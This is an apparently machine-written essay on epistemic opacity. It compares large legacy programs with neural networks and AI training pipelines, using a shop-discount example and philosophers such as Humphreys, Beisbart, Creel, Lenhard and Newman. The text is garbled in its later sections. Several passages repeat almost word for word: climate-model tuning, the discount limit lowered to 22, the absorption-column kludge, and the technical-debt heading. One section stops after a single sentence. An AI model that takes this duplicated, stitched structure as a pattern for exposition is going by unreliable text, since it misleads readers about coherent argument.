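# Opacity from accumulated history and scale in software and AI training pipelines

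## What it means for a readable system to be opaque

A process is epistemically opaque when people cannot know or understand everything that matters about how it produces its results. Philosophers of science took up the term to describe computer simulations, and writers on artificial intelligence now apply it to neural networks, which consist largely of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. Ordinary computer programs can be opaque too, for other reasons. A competent programmer can usually say what any line of a program does, but if the program is large and old, there may be nobody who can say how the whole will behave or why it is structured as it is.

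Source code is the text of a program as programmers write and read it. They divide it into routines, short named pieces that each do one job, and group the routines into modules that a programmer should be able to understand, test and change separately. This is meant to make programs easier to understand. It mostly works, but a very small example can show how it fails.

### Three routines and a discount

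Suppose that a shop keeps records of its customers and gives a discount to young groups. Three routines do the work, and three different people wrote them in different years. In plain words they run like this:

```
age_of(customer):      give the recorded age, or -1 if there is none
average_age(group):    add up age_of(each customer), divide by their number
gets_discount(group):  yes if average_age(group) is below 25, otherwise no
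```

The first routine has to return a number, so it returns -1 when a customer's age is missing. This is a safe signal to anyone who knows to look for it, because no customer is minus one year old. The second routine calculates a group's average age with the usual formula, and the third applies the shop's rule that a group with an average age below 25 gets a discount. Suppose a group of three has one customer aged 30, one aged 40, and one who never gave an age. The second routine computes (30 + 40 - 1) / 3 = 23, so the group gets the discount even though the two known ages average 35.

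It is hard to say which line is wrong. Each routine does what its author meant, and a reviewer who read them one at a time would probably pass all three. The problem is the second author's belief that every number the first routine returns is an age, which isn't written in any of the routines.

The fault is also easy to miss. If a fourth customer, aged 35, joins the group, the average becomes (30 + 40 + 35 - 1) / 4 = 26. The average is still wrong, but the group correctly gets no discount, so a tester who tried this group would notice nothing wrong. If the known ages average 35, the shop makes a visible mistake only when more than about 28 per cent of the group lack a recorded age.

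Once somebody notices the problem, they can fix it with a short change that leaves the unknown ages out of the average, though someone must still decide what to do with a group that has no recorded ages. Changing the -1 would be riskier, since other routines in the shop's software may by now depend on it.

### Size, interaction and history

Three ingredients can make a program like this hard to understand as a whole, and the example contains them in very unequal amounts.

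The three routines in this example fit on a page, and a reader who sees them together has a good chance of spotting the problem. In a program of 10,000 routines, nobody sees them all together. The number of pairs also grows from 3 to 49,995,000, and although most of those pairs have nothing to do with each other, a reader has to find out which ones do. Size alone, though, is fairly harmless. A table of a million postcodes is long, but a reader can check it entry by entry, and ten people can check it in a tenth of the time.

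Interaction is the main source of opacity in the example, because no routine produces the wrong discount by itself. Interaction can also make a very small system hard to understand. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, cites Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells, each alive or dead, in which a cell's next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its neighbours are alive. The rules take a minute to learn, but it is very difficult to understand how a particular pattern comes about from them, even though no past decision has been forgotten.

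History explains why the interaction went unnoticed. The person who chose the -1 had a good reason, but recorded only the convention in the code. If the first two authors had shared an office, there might have been no fault. History in this sense is more than age, because even a month-old program may be opaque if its authors left last week. An old program need not be opaque because of its age if its authors wrote down their reasons and later maintainers read them.

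People noticed fairly long ago that programs grow into this condition. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, an MIT master's thesis supervised by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, Rosenberg (1980) listed "evolutionary systems" as a separate source of incomprehensibility, alongside complexity and the process of programming. She worried more about systems that had evolved into their present form, with no well-formed theory behind them, and could hardly be said to have authors than about coding errors or obscure programming.

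Opacity of scale and history arises from the number of a system's parts, their interaction and past decisions, even though a reader can read each part. Dividing work among many people does not necessarily produce it. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes how Prony organised the calculation of mathematical tables during the French Revolution for the change to the decimal system. Many human computers each carried out a small step and needed to understand nothing beyond it, but a leading mathematician could survey the whole process and, in principle, check every step. Charles Babbage took this arrangement as a model for his calculating engine. The position is nearly the reverse in the shop's software, where anyone who can program can follow any step but there may be no one who can survey the whole.

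### Weights and training pipelines

The individual parts of a neural network are hard to read. A small network that does the shop's job could take in three ages, pass them through four units, and output a yes or a no. Each unit multiplies the three ages by three numbers, adds the products and one further number, and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. The network then multiplies the four results by four more numbers, adds the products and one last number, and answers yes if the total is above zero. These 3 × 4 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 21 numbers are the network's weights, which determine its outputs. They are set by a training program rather than a person. The program typically starts from random values and changes them a little at a time until the network's answers agree well enough with a set of examples.

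Suppose one of the weights comes out as 0.37. A reader can see that it multiplies the second age on the way into the third unit. But the question of what it is for may have no answer, because if all the numbers going into the third unit were doubled and the number that multiplies its result were halved, the network would give exactly the same answers for every possible group, with 0.74 in place of 0.37. The -1 in the old routine stands for "age unknown", though it looks just as arbitrary on the page. Its author could have explained this to anyone who asked, and a programmer who learns it can use it to predict what the program will do.

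This second condition, opacity of parts, occurs when single components have no meaning that a reader can state, though groups of weights may still do something that a researcher can identify. Even a network of 21 numbers can have it. People can sometimes still know the whole. For a network this small, a computer could list the answer for each of the roughly 1.4 million combinations of three ages from 0 to 110, and a person could look at where yes turns into no. Unreadable parts can therefore occur in a system that people can survey as a whole, and readable parts in one that they can't, which is at least a first reason to distinguish the two conditions.

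Real AI systems contain both. A training pipeline is the code, data, settings, graders and machines that produce, test and serve a trained model. A grader is a program, sometimes itself a model, that scores the trained model's outputs. Much of a pipeline is ordinary source code and grows the way other software does. For example, an old script might write -1 wherever a score is missing, while a newer script averages the scores to decide which examples to keep for training. Any programmer could read both scripts and might notice the problem, but its effects end up in the model's weights, which can't be understood by reading them. Whether this is two kinds of opacity or one kind with two causes depends on what opacity is.

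### Humphreys's definitions

Most of the literature starts from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science who was writing about computer simulations. In his book *Extending Ourselves* (2004), he called the relation between the initial and final states of many simulations opaque because "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification", in a passage Beisbart quotes. The book calls a process transparent, in a passage Greif reproduces in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, if an agent can break it down into modular steps that are acceptable "both individually and in combination with the others". The requirement about combination matters for readable programs like the shop's, whose routines are acceptable individually but not in combination.

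Humphreys (2008) gave a more general definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, which appeared online in 2008 and in print in 2009. He defined a process as opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when it has at least one "epistemically relevant" element that X does not know about at t. He also defined a stronger notion, in which a process is *essentially* opaque to X exactly when X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements. The book had used a single term, and Humphreys now thought it useful to separate the weaker sense from the stronger.

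Both definitions mention an agent, and the first also mentions a time. Let X be the programmer who wrote the averaging routine and t the day she wrote it. She does not know that -1 can come back in place of an age, so the process is opaque to her. The next day she reads the first routine, and the process becomes transparent to her although the code has not changed. San Pedro concludes in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that a process may be opaque to an agent at one time and transparent to the same agent at another. The definition of essential opacity does not mention a time because it depends only on what the agent is capable of, which San Pedro assumes stays constant. Rosenberg wrote in 1980 that incomprehensibility does not belong to a system in the way that colour belongs to an orange. Her example was an airline reservation system, which may be perfectly clear to the clerks who use it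 every day but not to the analysts who have to modify it.

The definitions also concern processes, whereas source code is a text. Humphreys insisted on this distinction for simulations. He thought it a category mistake to call a file of code a simulation, since there is no simulation until the code runs. This distinction makes the idea of a readable but opaque system much less paradoxical. A person can read any line of the text and still not know what happens when a machine executes millions of those lines in an order, and on data, that no reader has gone through.

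It is harder to say whether a large old program is essentially opaque to human beings. Humphreys argued that simulations are, because their computations are so fast and complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them. His argument depends on the qualification "in practice". He quoted the philosopher Manfred Stöckler's remark that in principle everything in a simulation could be worked out without computers, and treated it as an example of philosophical fantasy. Greif also reads essential opacity as a matter of real-world limits that an agent cannot realistically overcome. But such limits can change. Humphreys himself granted that if mathematicians found exact solutions to a model's equations, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear. He mentions old code only in passing, when he lists the difficulty of extending models written in legacy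 software among the things specific to simulation. For a program like the shop's, but with ten thousand routines instead of three, it is an open question how much of the opacity better records, simpler design or tools that analyze code faster than people can could remove, and how much would remain for anyone with a human memory and lifespan.

The definitions also do not distinguish an agent who cannot read the elements of a process from one who can read each element but never finishes reading them all. They therefore cover both the neural network and the old program, but do not establish whether both have the same kind of opacity. Later philosophers have asked which elements count as relevant, and whether someone who knew them all would understand the process.

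In practice, the time in the first definition is often a deadline. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (Schliesser, 2026) describes a system as opaque when the person who has to decide, or who bears the responsibility, cannot survey the steps from input to output in time. By Schliesser's definition, a program may be opaque to the shop's manager, who has to give or refuse the discount this afternoon, even if a team could work through it by next spring.

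This opacity creates a problem of trust. Rosenberg thought that people who use an incomprehensible system must either do its work themselves or accept its output uncritically, and that accepting it takes them from reliance to unjustified trust. That conclusion may be too quick, since plenty of people rely sensibly on thermometers they could not explain. Humphreys notes a much older dispute about whether users of a scientific instrument must know what goes on inside it to know that its readings are accurate. The comparison with instruments is weaker when the makers cannot survey the whole system either, because users then cannot rely on the makers' understanding. They must rely mostly on the system's past performance and whatever tests somebody thought to run. Both are useful, but they can miss cases that have not yet come up. If the shop's first thousand groups had all given their ages, its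 software would have a perfect record on discounts, but it could still fail if the next group's ages were 30, 40 and unknown.

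## Conceptual arguments: one kind of opacity or two

Other philosophers have tried to repair Humphreys's definition, and their versions differ in how they classify a program like the shop's once it has grown to ten thousand routines. Some put it in the same class as a neural network. Others separate the two, though not always by whether their parts are readable.

### Steps that nobody can check

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, treat a computation as a kind of argument, with its inputs and rules as the premises and its output as the conclusion. The elements that matter are the steps between them. On their definition, a process is opaque to an agent who doesn't have access to all the steps of this justification and can't survey them. An agent can lack access because a machine produces and discards steps faster than anyone can follow. Even when every step is written down,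 an agent may be unable to survey them because there are too many for a person to check in the time available.

The idea of surveying comes from a dispute about mathematical proof. Appel and Haken used a computer to check more than a thousand configurations in their proof of the four-colour theorem, which concerns the colouring of maps. The philosopher Tymoczko called the proof unsurveyable because no mathematician could check them all by hand. Beisbart notes that Teller disagreed and thought Appel and Haken had surveyed the configurations with a computer's help.

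What counts as a single step depends on what the agent already knows. Durán and Formanek's example is the half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits. Someone who understands the half-adder may take its result as given. Someone who understands the rest of the processor in this way can justify every step of a program that prints "hello world". Justifying every step of a larger program would take too long.

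On this account, a program of ten thousand routines and a neural network are opaque for the same reason. A person could check any single line or multiplication, but not all of them. So there is only one kind of opacity, and it does not depend on how readable the parts are.

The shop's discount fits this definition awkwardly. For the group aged 30, 40 and unknown, every step of the arithmetic is correct. Someone who checked each step against the job of the routine that performs it would approve the whole justification. Durán and Formanek describe checking steps against a predefined set of rules, so the result depends on whose rules those are. The fault appears only when someone checks the computation against the rule the shop intended, and a fully surveyable computation can break that rule.

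Durán and Formanek also answer Newman, who criticizes Humphreys and regards opacity as a symptom of bad engineering. Newman thinks that well-designed software is not opaque, because its modules make errors easier to find and correct. If he is right, opacity of scale and history comes mostly from poor engineering. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also produces some opacity, since modules deliberately hide their inner details from the programmers who use them. The -1 is a fair example, because the author of the averaging routine used the age routine without looking inside, though she could have done so in a minute. The reply shows that modules don't eliminate opacity, but Newman could still be right that they greatly reduce it.

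### Knowing every step and not knowing why

Beisbart thinks that uncheckable computation is only part of the problem. He argues that engineers have long known that nobody can check a simulation by hand, and they deal with this by testing programs on problems with known answers. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a simulation. She knows that a variable is larger than 1 at some step, and that one step earlier it was larger than 0.8 while two other variables were each larger than 0.1. She may still not grasp that the earlier values are the reason for the later one. She also may not be able to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong.

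He therefore calls a use of a method opaque to the extent that average scientists who have just built the method and applied it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why the outcome arose. Understanding includes being able to say how a slightly different set-up would change the outcome, and which set-up would have produced some other outcome. His example is HadCM3, a British climate model that predicted a global sea level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. The scientists knew its equations and starting conditions, but they would still have found it extremely hard to work out how a different treatment of clouds would change the figure, or what they would have to change to get 0.32 metres.

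Beisbart gives two reasons not to rely on changing the clouds in a climate model and running it again. The first is that such runs take a lot of processor time. He cites a figure of about four hours for one simulated month in a low-resolution version, and at that rate a 400-year run would take more than two years. This reason doesn't apply well to the shop, whose programmers can try thousands of invented groups in a morning. The second reason applies better. Reruns mostly show how outcomes vary with conditions inside the model, and are less useful for learning what would happen if the implementation were different. A programmer who wants to replace the -1 with something safer needs to know which other routines rely on it. She may not find out by trying more groups, because the routine that relies on it might be the one that prints the Christmas mailing.

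Opacity in Beisbart's sense is a matter of difficulty, so it comes in degrees, and a large program and a network would differ only in how opaque they are, if they differ at all. He leaves open whether machine learning is more opaque than simulation, but his analysis suggests a reason why it might be. Someone could explain a simulation's outcome through the electronics, through the computations, or through the model that the programmers meant the computations to represent. The first two explanations are too long for anyone to know, but the third is within reach. For example, the simulated sea rises by 0.44 metres because the model's equations imply this, and tests give some reason to think that the program solves them well enough.

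The shop's software allows a similar explanation. We can say that a group got a discount because its average age was below 25. This is false for the group with a missing age, but a programmer can still use it to work out what should have happened and where to start looking. For the small network with 21 weights that could do the same job, the only such model is the shop's rule, which the network may not have learned.

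### Algorithm, code and run

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge a person can have about a program. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with a particular machine and particular data. Creel argues that a person can have any of these without the others. The shop's manager may know the rule about 25 and nothing about the code, while a programmer who knows how the routines fit together may not know that one customer's age is missing today. Creel's own example of a problem with a run, which nobody could find by reading the code, is cosmic rays flipping bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes.

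A readable but unmanageable program mainly lacks structural transparency. In Creel's view, structural transparency requires understanding how the parts of the code bring about the result, so reading the code isn't enough. Tracing one path through the program isn't enough either, since that path might lead straight to an error message. Creel calls the structural opacity of a large climate or cosmology simulation "an accidental function of size and accretion", because a similar but smaller program would be easier to understand.

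This opacity can still do damage. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, computed the same function with two standard software packages and compared the results. They found coding errors unknown to the cosmologists who relied on the packages.

A neural network is nearly the reverse case. Given the inputs and weights, a person could trace every unit's response, at least in a smaller network, and in that sense know how the code works. But this would not reveal the rule the network has learned, so the network lacks functional transparency.

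Kludges complicate that division. A kludge is a local fix that has no basis in theory, which a programmer adds because it makes the program work. Climate models accumulate kludges as their builders join separate models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. Creel treats kludges as an obstacle to functional transparency because they may change which algorithm the program follows. If that is right, an old program with enough kludges can lack functional transparency, just as a network does.

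### Sorting opacity by its source

Burrell (2016) identified three sources of opacity in machine learning, which Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, give as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Secrecy and illiteracy are no obstacle to a competent programmer who has all the code, so only scale and complexity could explain the opacity of the shop's program. But Burrell meant more than length. In a passage that Creel quotes, she describes a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the human scale of reasoning and interpretation. Ten thousand routines may be too many to read, but the programmers who wrote each one were reasoning on a human scale.

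According to Doboszewski and Elder, Boge (2022) distinguishes opacity about *how* a deep neural network (one with several layers of units) learns from opacity about *what* it learns. The nearest equivalents for an old program are how it reached its present form and what it now does. Answering one of these questions about a program tends to help answer the other, since someone who finds out why the first author chose -1 also finds out what it means. It is much less clear that knowing the history of a network's weight would help explain what the weight does.

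In *On the opacity of deep neural networks*, Søgaard similarly distinguishes opacity about why a trained network gives a certain output from opacity about why training gave its weights their values. He argues that each kind stems from only one of five common properties of such networks. Size is one of the five, and opacity from size alone would be the same kind that a very long program has.

Humphreys's later work with Alvarado offers a sharper way to separate the cases. They called a representation opaque if people cannot scrutinise, analyse, interpret and understand how it represents the states of a system, or the rules that lead from one state to the next. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, explains how this applies to deep networks. In many scientific models, most variables stand for something in the world, so the representation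 is local. In a deep network it is usually distributed, meaning that many units together represent one feature and each unit helps to represent many. It is also implicit, in that finding out what it refers to takes further inferences, which often nobody knows how to make.

The shop's program has little representational opacity, because its numbers stand for things that a programmer can name. Yet it may still be unmanageable, and Beisbart makes the same point with Conway's Game of Life. Representational opacity therefore describes opacity of parts well but opacity in general poorly.

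*Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (Sommerville, Cliff and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two kinds of complexity in software systems. Complexity is *epistemic* when the relationships among a system's elements are fairly stable and understandable in principle, but too numerous for anyone to understand in practice. It is *inherent* when the relationships keep changing with the system's use and surroundings. Inherent complexity is typical of what the paper calls coalitions of systems, in which separate owners run programs that interact and nobody is in charge of the whole.

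Sommerville and colleagues use the example of the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by more than 600 points in about ten minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The official inquiry named one unusually urgent $4.1 billion sale of futures as the trigger, and many firms' trading programs reacted to it and to each other. They say that these interactions, rather than software bugs, caused the failure by creating conditions that none of the programs' owners or developers had foreseen.

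A large program with one owner has mostly epistemic complexity, which better tools and enough patience could reduce. But if the shop buys its customer records from a supplier, the supplier might start marking missing ages with 999 instead of -1. The average for the group aged 30, 40 and unknown would then jump from 23 to about 356, and the discount would disappear although nobody at the shop had changed anything. Nobody could have predicted this by reading the shop's own code. Sommerville's distinction is therefore useful for dividing up the opacity that comes from scale and history, but it doesn't separate that opacity from the opacity of a network's weights.

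### A multiplication is as readable as a line of code

One objection to separating neural networks from programs is that a neural network is a program. Anyone who can follow the averaging routine can follow a network's multiplications and additions. In a chapter of Grünke's *Computer-Based Methods of Knowledge Generation in Science* (2022), Grünke and Boge describe both simulations and networks as algorithmically transparent, because the code fixes every step and anyone with access can look up the rule.

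The objection also works in the other direction, because a finer description can make a readable program unreadable. The simulation software for ATLAS, a particle detector at CERN, has about a million lines of code. Grünke and Boge estimate that a compiler may turn these into a hundred million processor instructions, and hardly anyone could say what a given instruction is for. A coarser description can make a network readable again, for instance as "a thing that takes three ages and says yes to young groups". If every system has readable and unreadable levels, opacity of parts may just depend on which level we choose.

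Beisbart had already raised a version of this objection against Humphreys. A scientist can know something about every step of a simulation if it is divided into a few large computations, but if it is divided into single additions, it is doubtful that each addition matters. Greif (2022) concludes more broadly that the transparency of an AI model is not an absolute measure of its algorithms' properties, and that the elements that matter lie on several levels above the computation.

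To find out what is left of the distinction, Grünke and Boge bring in Laplace's demon, an imaginary being with human abilities enormously enlarged. The demon could work through every step of the ATLAS code, and through every step of a network's training as well. To that extent, both are opaque only because people are limited. (A coalition of systems might be harder for it, since it would also have to know what the supplier will decide next month.)

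They nevertheless find different limits on understanding in the two cases. People can't understand the ATLAS code because of its complexity: it combines many models with many free parameters, its documentation is usually sloppy, and it has too many authors to consult. Networks are complex too. One they discuss has five layers of 300 units, which gives more than a trillion paths through those layers. But they think the method adds its own opacity, because the training program may adjust the weights over tens of thousands of rounds without a researcher choosing any of the adjustments.

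Automation can't fully explain the difference, because a compiler also produces its output without anybody deciding on each instruction. Its output is less mysterious because nearly every instruction comes from a line of source code that somebody wrote for a reason.

A reader can ask both what a piece of a program does and what it is for. The comparison with 25 in the shop's software checks whether one number is smaller than another, and it is there because the shop gives discounts to young groups. These purposes connect the levels of a program. An instruction serves a line, the line serves a routine, and the routine serves the shop's rule, so a reader who gets lost on one level can move to the next. A reader of the network can also say what the multiplication by 0.37 does, and the network as a whole has a purpose, but nobody designed intermediate purposes to connect the two.

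One of Creel's examples shows that the difference has practical consequences. Google researchers generated pictures of what an image-recognition network had learned to identify as dumbbells, and found that the pictures included arms. Perhaps the network had never been trained on a picture of a dumbbell without an arm holding it. In ordinary software, a programmer would look for the routine that adds the arms and change it. Creel notes that it is hard to tell which part of a network to modify, and that researchers typically retrain it instead, perhaps with added pictures of dumbbells that nobody is holding.

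This does not depend on whether the parts are words or numbers. A network that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1 needs two weights and a threshold. A person can set both weights to 1 and the threshold to 1.5 and explain each choice, because one input alone gives 1, which is below the threshold, and both together give 2, which is above it. Those weights are as readable as a line of code. The reply works for trained weights because a search produced them and nobody chose them for a reason.

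### Code whose purpose nobody remembers

The problem with this reply is that the reasons for code get lost. Suppose the averaging routine contains a line that adds 1 to the average if the group has exactly seven members. Everyone who worked on the routine has left, and there is no comment or note about the line. It could correct for an old promotion or work around a fault in a cash register that the shop has since thrown out. A programmer can say exactly what the line does but has no idea what it is for, and she is in the same position with the 0.37.

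The line still has a purpose in the sense that somebody once had one in mind, and an old email might help someone recover it. But if no record survives, that purpose is no use to the person who has to decide today whether to delete the line. Humphreys's definition concerns what an agent knows at a given time, so by that standard the line and the weight are equally opaque. Kludges are worse still, because the programmers who wrote them may have known only that the program ran with them and crashed without them, which is rather similar to the reason a training program keeps a change to a weight.

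The forgotten line still differs from a weight in some ways. It is about groups and their size, so a programmer can make sensible guesses about it. She can also work out that it changes the discount only for groups of seven whose true average is at least 24 but below 25, whereas a change to the 0.37 affects the network's total for nearly every group in which the third unit is active. But she can trust her calculation only if she knows that no other routine uses the average, and in a program of ten thousand routines she may not know that. If the line's purpose has been forgotten and the program is too large for her to trace the line's effects, little distinguishes it from a weight.

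Someone wrote the line of code for a reason, but the record of that reason is gone. Researchers could in principle log every value the weight ever had and the calculation behind each change, but the log would not contain the kind of reason the programmer is looking for, only the fact that each change was supposed to bring the answers closer to the examples. Finding old documents can therefore make an old program readable again, but there is no obvious equivalent for a network.

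Genetic programming makes it hard to draw a sharp boundary between the two kinds of opacity. In Creel's description, a computer generates many small programs, tries them on a task, keeps the fittest, and swaps and randomly changes pieces of their code to make the next generation. A programmer can read the resulting source code line by line, but nobody wrote any of those lines for a purpose. Creel says that people often find the final algorithm hard to understand. Such a program therefore seems to have opacity of parts even though it consists of ordinary code.

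There seem to be two ways for a system to become opaque, and they call for different remedies. On Beisbart's definition, both are sources of a single condition, the difficulty of knowing and understanding why an outcome arose. A system can fall between the two, depending on how many of its parts still have a purpose that somebody can state, and that number goes down in a neglected program.

### Where papers of 2026 draw the line

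Recent papers tend not to distinguish between code and weights. Doboszewski and Elder, writing about astronomers who make images of black holes, adopt a definition that Winsberg proposed for climate models. Under this definition, a model is opaque to the extent that the people who build and use it don't fully understand which of its features account for its successes and failures. The definition applies as easily to the shop's software as to a neural network.

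With this definition, Doboszewski and Elder judge some hand-built simulations to be a more serious problem than machine learning. The simulations of hot plasma around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, are opaque in a way that limits what astronomers can infer from them, and machine-learning methods that depend on those simulations inherit this limitation. Doboszewski and Elder worry less about the opacity of the learning methods themselves, provided that other methods can check the results independently, because they care most about whether something outside an opaque method can expose its mistakes. Their argument resembles Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism, which bases trust in a process on its reliability rather than on insight into how it works.

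Ratti comes closer to separating the two kinds of opacity because he confines opacity to part of the machine-learning pipeline. He argues that the network builds its own internal representations, but people define the problem, collect and clean the data, and choose how to measure success. Opacity also matters more for some aims than for others. In cancer research, an opaque model does little to explain how tumours arise, but researchers can still check its tumour classifications against clinical and laboratory measurements.

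He is surely right that people make most of these choices, but it doesn't follow that anyone can survey them afterwards, so opacity from scale and history can grow in the human part of the pipeline. One of his own examples is the wish to build systems that use few resources. A team can measure resource use by elapsed time, arithmetic operations or passes through the training data. A colleague who joins two years later will be able to read the chosen measure in a settings file, but may find nobody who remembers why the team chose it.

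*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) instead distinguishes two kinds of opacity within a neural network. Prediction opacity concerns the function the network has learned, and learning opacity concerns how the network learned it. The paper treats complexity as a possible major contributor to learning opacity and uses three properties from the study of natural complex systems: sensitivity to initial conditions, feedback, and sensitivity to context. All three are properties of interacting parts, and a system can have them whether or not anyone can read the parts. The trading programs in the Flash Crash arguably had feedback and sensitivity to context, although each firm could read its own code. In this respect, a training run is more like a market of readable programs than like the unreadable weights it produces.

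Many cloud processes are far too small for a climate model to represent, so modellers replace them with simplified formulas that contain adjustable numbers. One such number might control how much moisture the air takes up. Modellers choose its value by looking at the behaviour of the whole model, such as the average cloud cover in the tropics, while keeping the other numbers fixed. Lenhard writes that a cloud scheme typically has more than two dozen of these numbers, most with no clear physical meaning. Because modellers tune them to the overall result, errors in different parts of the model compensate for each other.

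The shop could get into the same position. Suppose the manager sees too many older groups getting discounts and lowers the limit from 25 to 22 without looking for the cause. The group aged 30, 40 and unknown, with its false average of 23, now correctly gets no discount. Years later, a programmer finds the -1 and leaves unknown ages out of the average. A group aged 20, 26 and unknown used to get a discount because its false average was 15. Its correct average is 23, which is below the original limit of 25 but above the new limit of 22, so it now gets none. To anyone testing the program, the correct repair appears to have broken something that worked.

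A better cloud sub-model can have the same problem. According to Lenhard, modellers have to develop it for years, and then it has to compete with an older one they have already tuned to fit.

His example of kludging comes from a chemical engineering laboratory. The engineers were simulating an absorption column, a large steel structure in which reactions take place, using commercial software whose code they could not see. Everyone in the field knew this code was poor, so the engineers altered their own code until the simulation gave the expected results in known cases. Anyone reading the engineers' code will find changes that make sense only given faults in the commercial code, which the reader can't see either.

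Lenhard admits that programmers could in principle avoid all of this, since they know how to keep modules separate and document them. In practice they have deadlines and changing requirements, and they borrow software that doesn't quite fit. Adapting the connection between two modules is usually quicker than finding out why one of them misbehaves.

### Bad engineering and technical debt

Newman accepts much of this description but thinks it is a description of bad engineering.

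## Records of large, old programs: whether development history hides causes

Climate scientists often build a new model on the code of an old one. They add sub-models, of ice or vegetation for instance, and adjust the whole until it roughly matches the measured climate. Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that the way these models developed makes it extremely difficult or even impossible to tell how much each sub-model contributes to what the whole model gets right or wrong. Newman (2015), in *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity*, quotes their description of climate models as "the products of their contingent respective histories".

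If Lenhard and Winsberg are right, experiments reveal less about a climate model than about the shop's program. The shop's programmer can delete an unexplained line and see which discounts change. If she changed a line about clouds in a climate model, she could see the forecast change, but she could not attribute the difference to clouds alone, because it would also depend on the ocean, the ice and every earlier adjustment. Comparing the forecast with measurements would then test only the model as a whole. Lenhard and Winsberg call this confirmation holism, and they expect different models to keep giving different forecasts.

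A fair amount of evidence weighs against their claim. Programmers log their changes and list the faults they find, and climate scientists publish their attempts to explain their models' errors.

### How the past gets into the code

Lenhard and Winsberg give three causes, which O'Loughlin describes in detail in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*. The first is "fuzzy modularity". The sub-models interact throughout a run, and modellers build and test each new one inside a model that already contains others. The second is the use of kludges, which improve the current model but may do harm once the parts around them change. The third is what the philosopher William Wimsatt called generative entrenchment, in which a feature, even one there was never a good reason for, becomes hard to change once other parts depend on it.

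Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, puts more weight on tuning. Many cloud processes are much too small for a climate model to represent, so modellers replace them with simplified formulas that contain adjustable numbers, one of which might control how much moisture the air takes up. They adjust each number by looking at the behaviour of the whole model, such as the average cloud cover in the tropics, while taking the others as given. Lenhard writes that a cloud scheme typically has more than two dozen of these numbers and that most have no clear physical meaning. Tuning them to the overall result makes errors in different places compensate for each other.

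The shop could get into the same position. Suppose the manager sees too many older groups getting discounts and lowers the limit from 25 to 22 without looking for the cause. The group aged 30, 40 and unknown, with its false average of 23, now correctly gets no discount. Years later, a programmer finds the -1 and leaves unknown ages out of the average. A group aged 20, 26 and unknown used to get a discount because its false average was 15. Its correct average is 23, which would have earned a discount under the original limit but doesn't under the new one. The group loses its discount, so to anyone testing the program, the correct repair appears to have broken something that worked.

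The same problem can affect a better cloud sub-model. According to Lenhard, it takes many years to develop and then has to compete with an older one that modellers have already tuned.

His example of kludging comes from a chemical engineering laboratory. The engineers were simulating an absorption column, a large steel structure in which reactions take place, using commercial software whose code they could not see. Everyone in the field knew this code was poor, so the engineers altered their own code until the simulation gave the expected results in known cases. As a result, their code contains changes that make sense only as responses to faults in the commercial software.

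Lenhard admits that none of this has to happen. Programmers know how to keep modules separate and document them. But they have deadlines and changing requirements, and they borrow software that doesn't quite fit. Adapting the connection between two modules is usually quicker than finding out why one of them isn't working properly.

### Bad engineering and technical debt

Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, accepts that climate models have blurred boundaries and kludges, but he sees these as signs of bad engineering. He considers whether confirmation holism is unavoidable in modelling complex systems, comes from the habits of climate science, or comes from a failure to use existing sound engineering practices, and he argues for the last. He writes that the opacity of a large program is "not an essential characteristic arising from its size" but depends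 on how people developed the program, especially on its architecture, the basic decisions about how to divide the program into parts and how those parts communicate. He agrees that nobody can check every execution path, meaning every possible sequence of instructions through the program, but he thinks a well-designed program doesn't require this.

Newman connects opacity with technical debt, the later faults and maintenance work that result from earlier shortcuts in design or code, and writes that a kludge is "a software defect waiting to manifest itself". In the shop's program, returning -1 for an unknown age may have saved the first programmer an hour. If thirty later programmers each spend ten minutes finding out about it, they lose five hours in total, which is the interest on the debt, and the next programmer will still have to find out. If one of them forgets to check for -1, the shop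 starts giving discounts to the wrong people.

Newman differs most from Lenhard and Winsberg on whether the opacity of climate models can be removed. If it is technical debt, a team with enough time and money could remove it by reorganising the code. Newman is probably right that this makes the opacity non-essential in Humphreys's sense, since nothing about human nature prevents the work. But a scientist who has to explain a forecast this year has to use the model that exists. That model is still opaque to her under Humphreys's more general definition, which concerns what an agent knows at a given time.

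Some of the interaction also comes from the climate, because real clouds and oceans affect each other all the time. Newman grants that blurred boundaries may make a model more realistic, though he thinks they also make the software harder to test. A better architecture could remove accidental interactions, such as two modules using the same variable for different purposes, but the model would still have to let clouds affect the ocean.

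### Defects that cross boundaries

As evidence about large programs in general, Newman cites a study by Li and co-authors (2011) of defect records from a large commercial system that went through six releases in 17 years. The study compared defects within one component with defects that spanned several. Newman reports that those spanning several components took more than 20 times as many changes to correct and were 6 to 8 times more likely to persist from one release to the next.

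Li and co-authors also found 80 per cent of the multiple-component defects in 20 per cent of the components. On average, a component in that fifth had 16 times as many of these defects as a component elsewhere. These components also tended to stay defect-prone from release to release.

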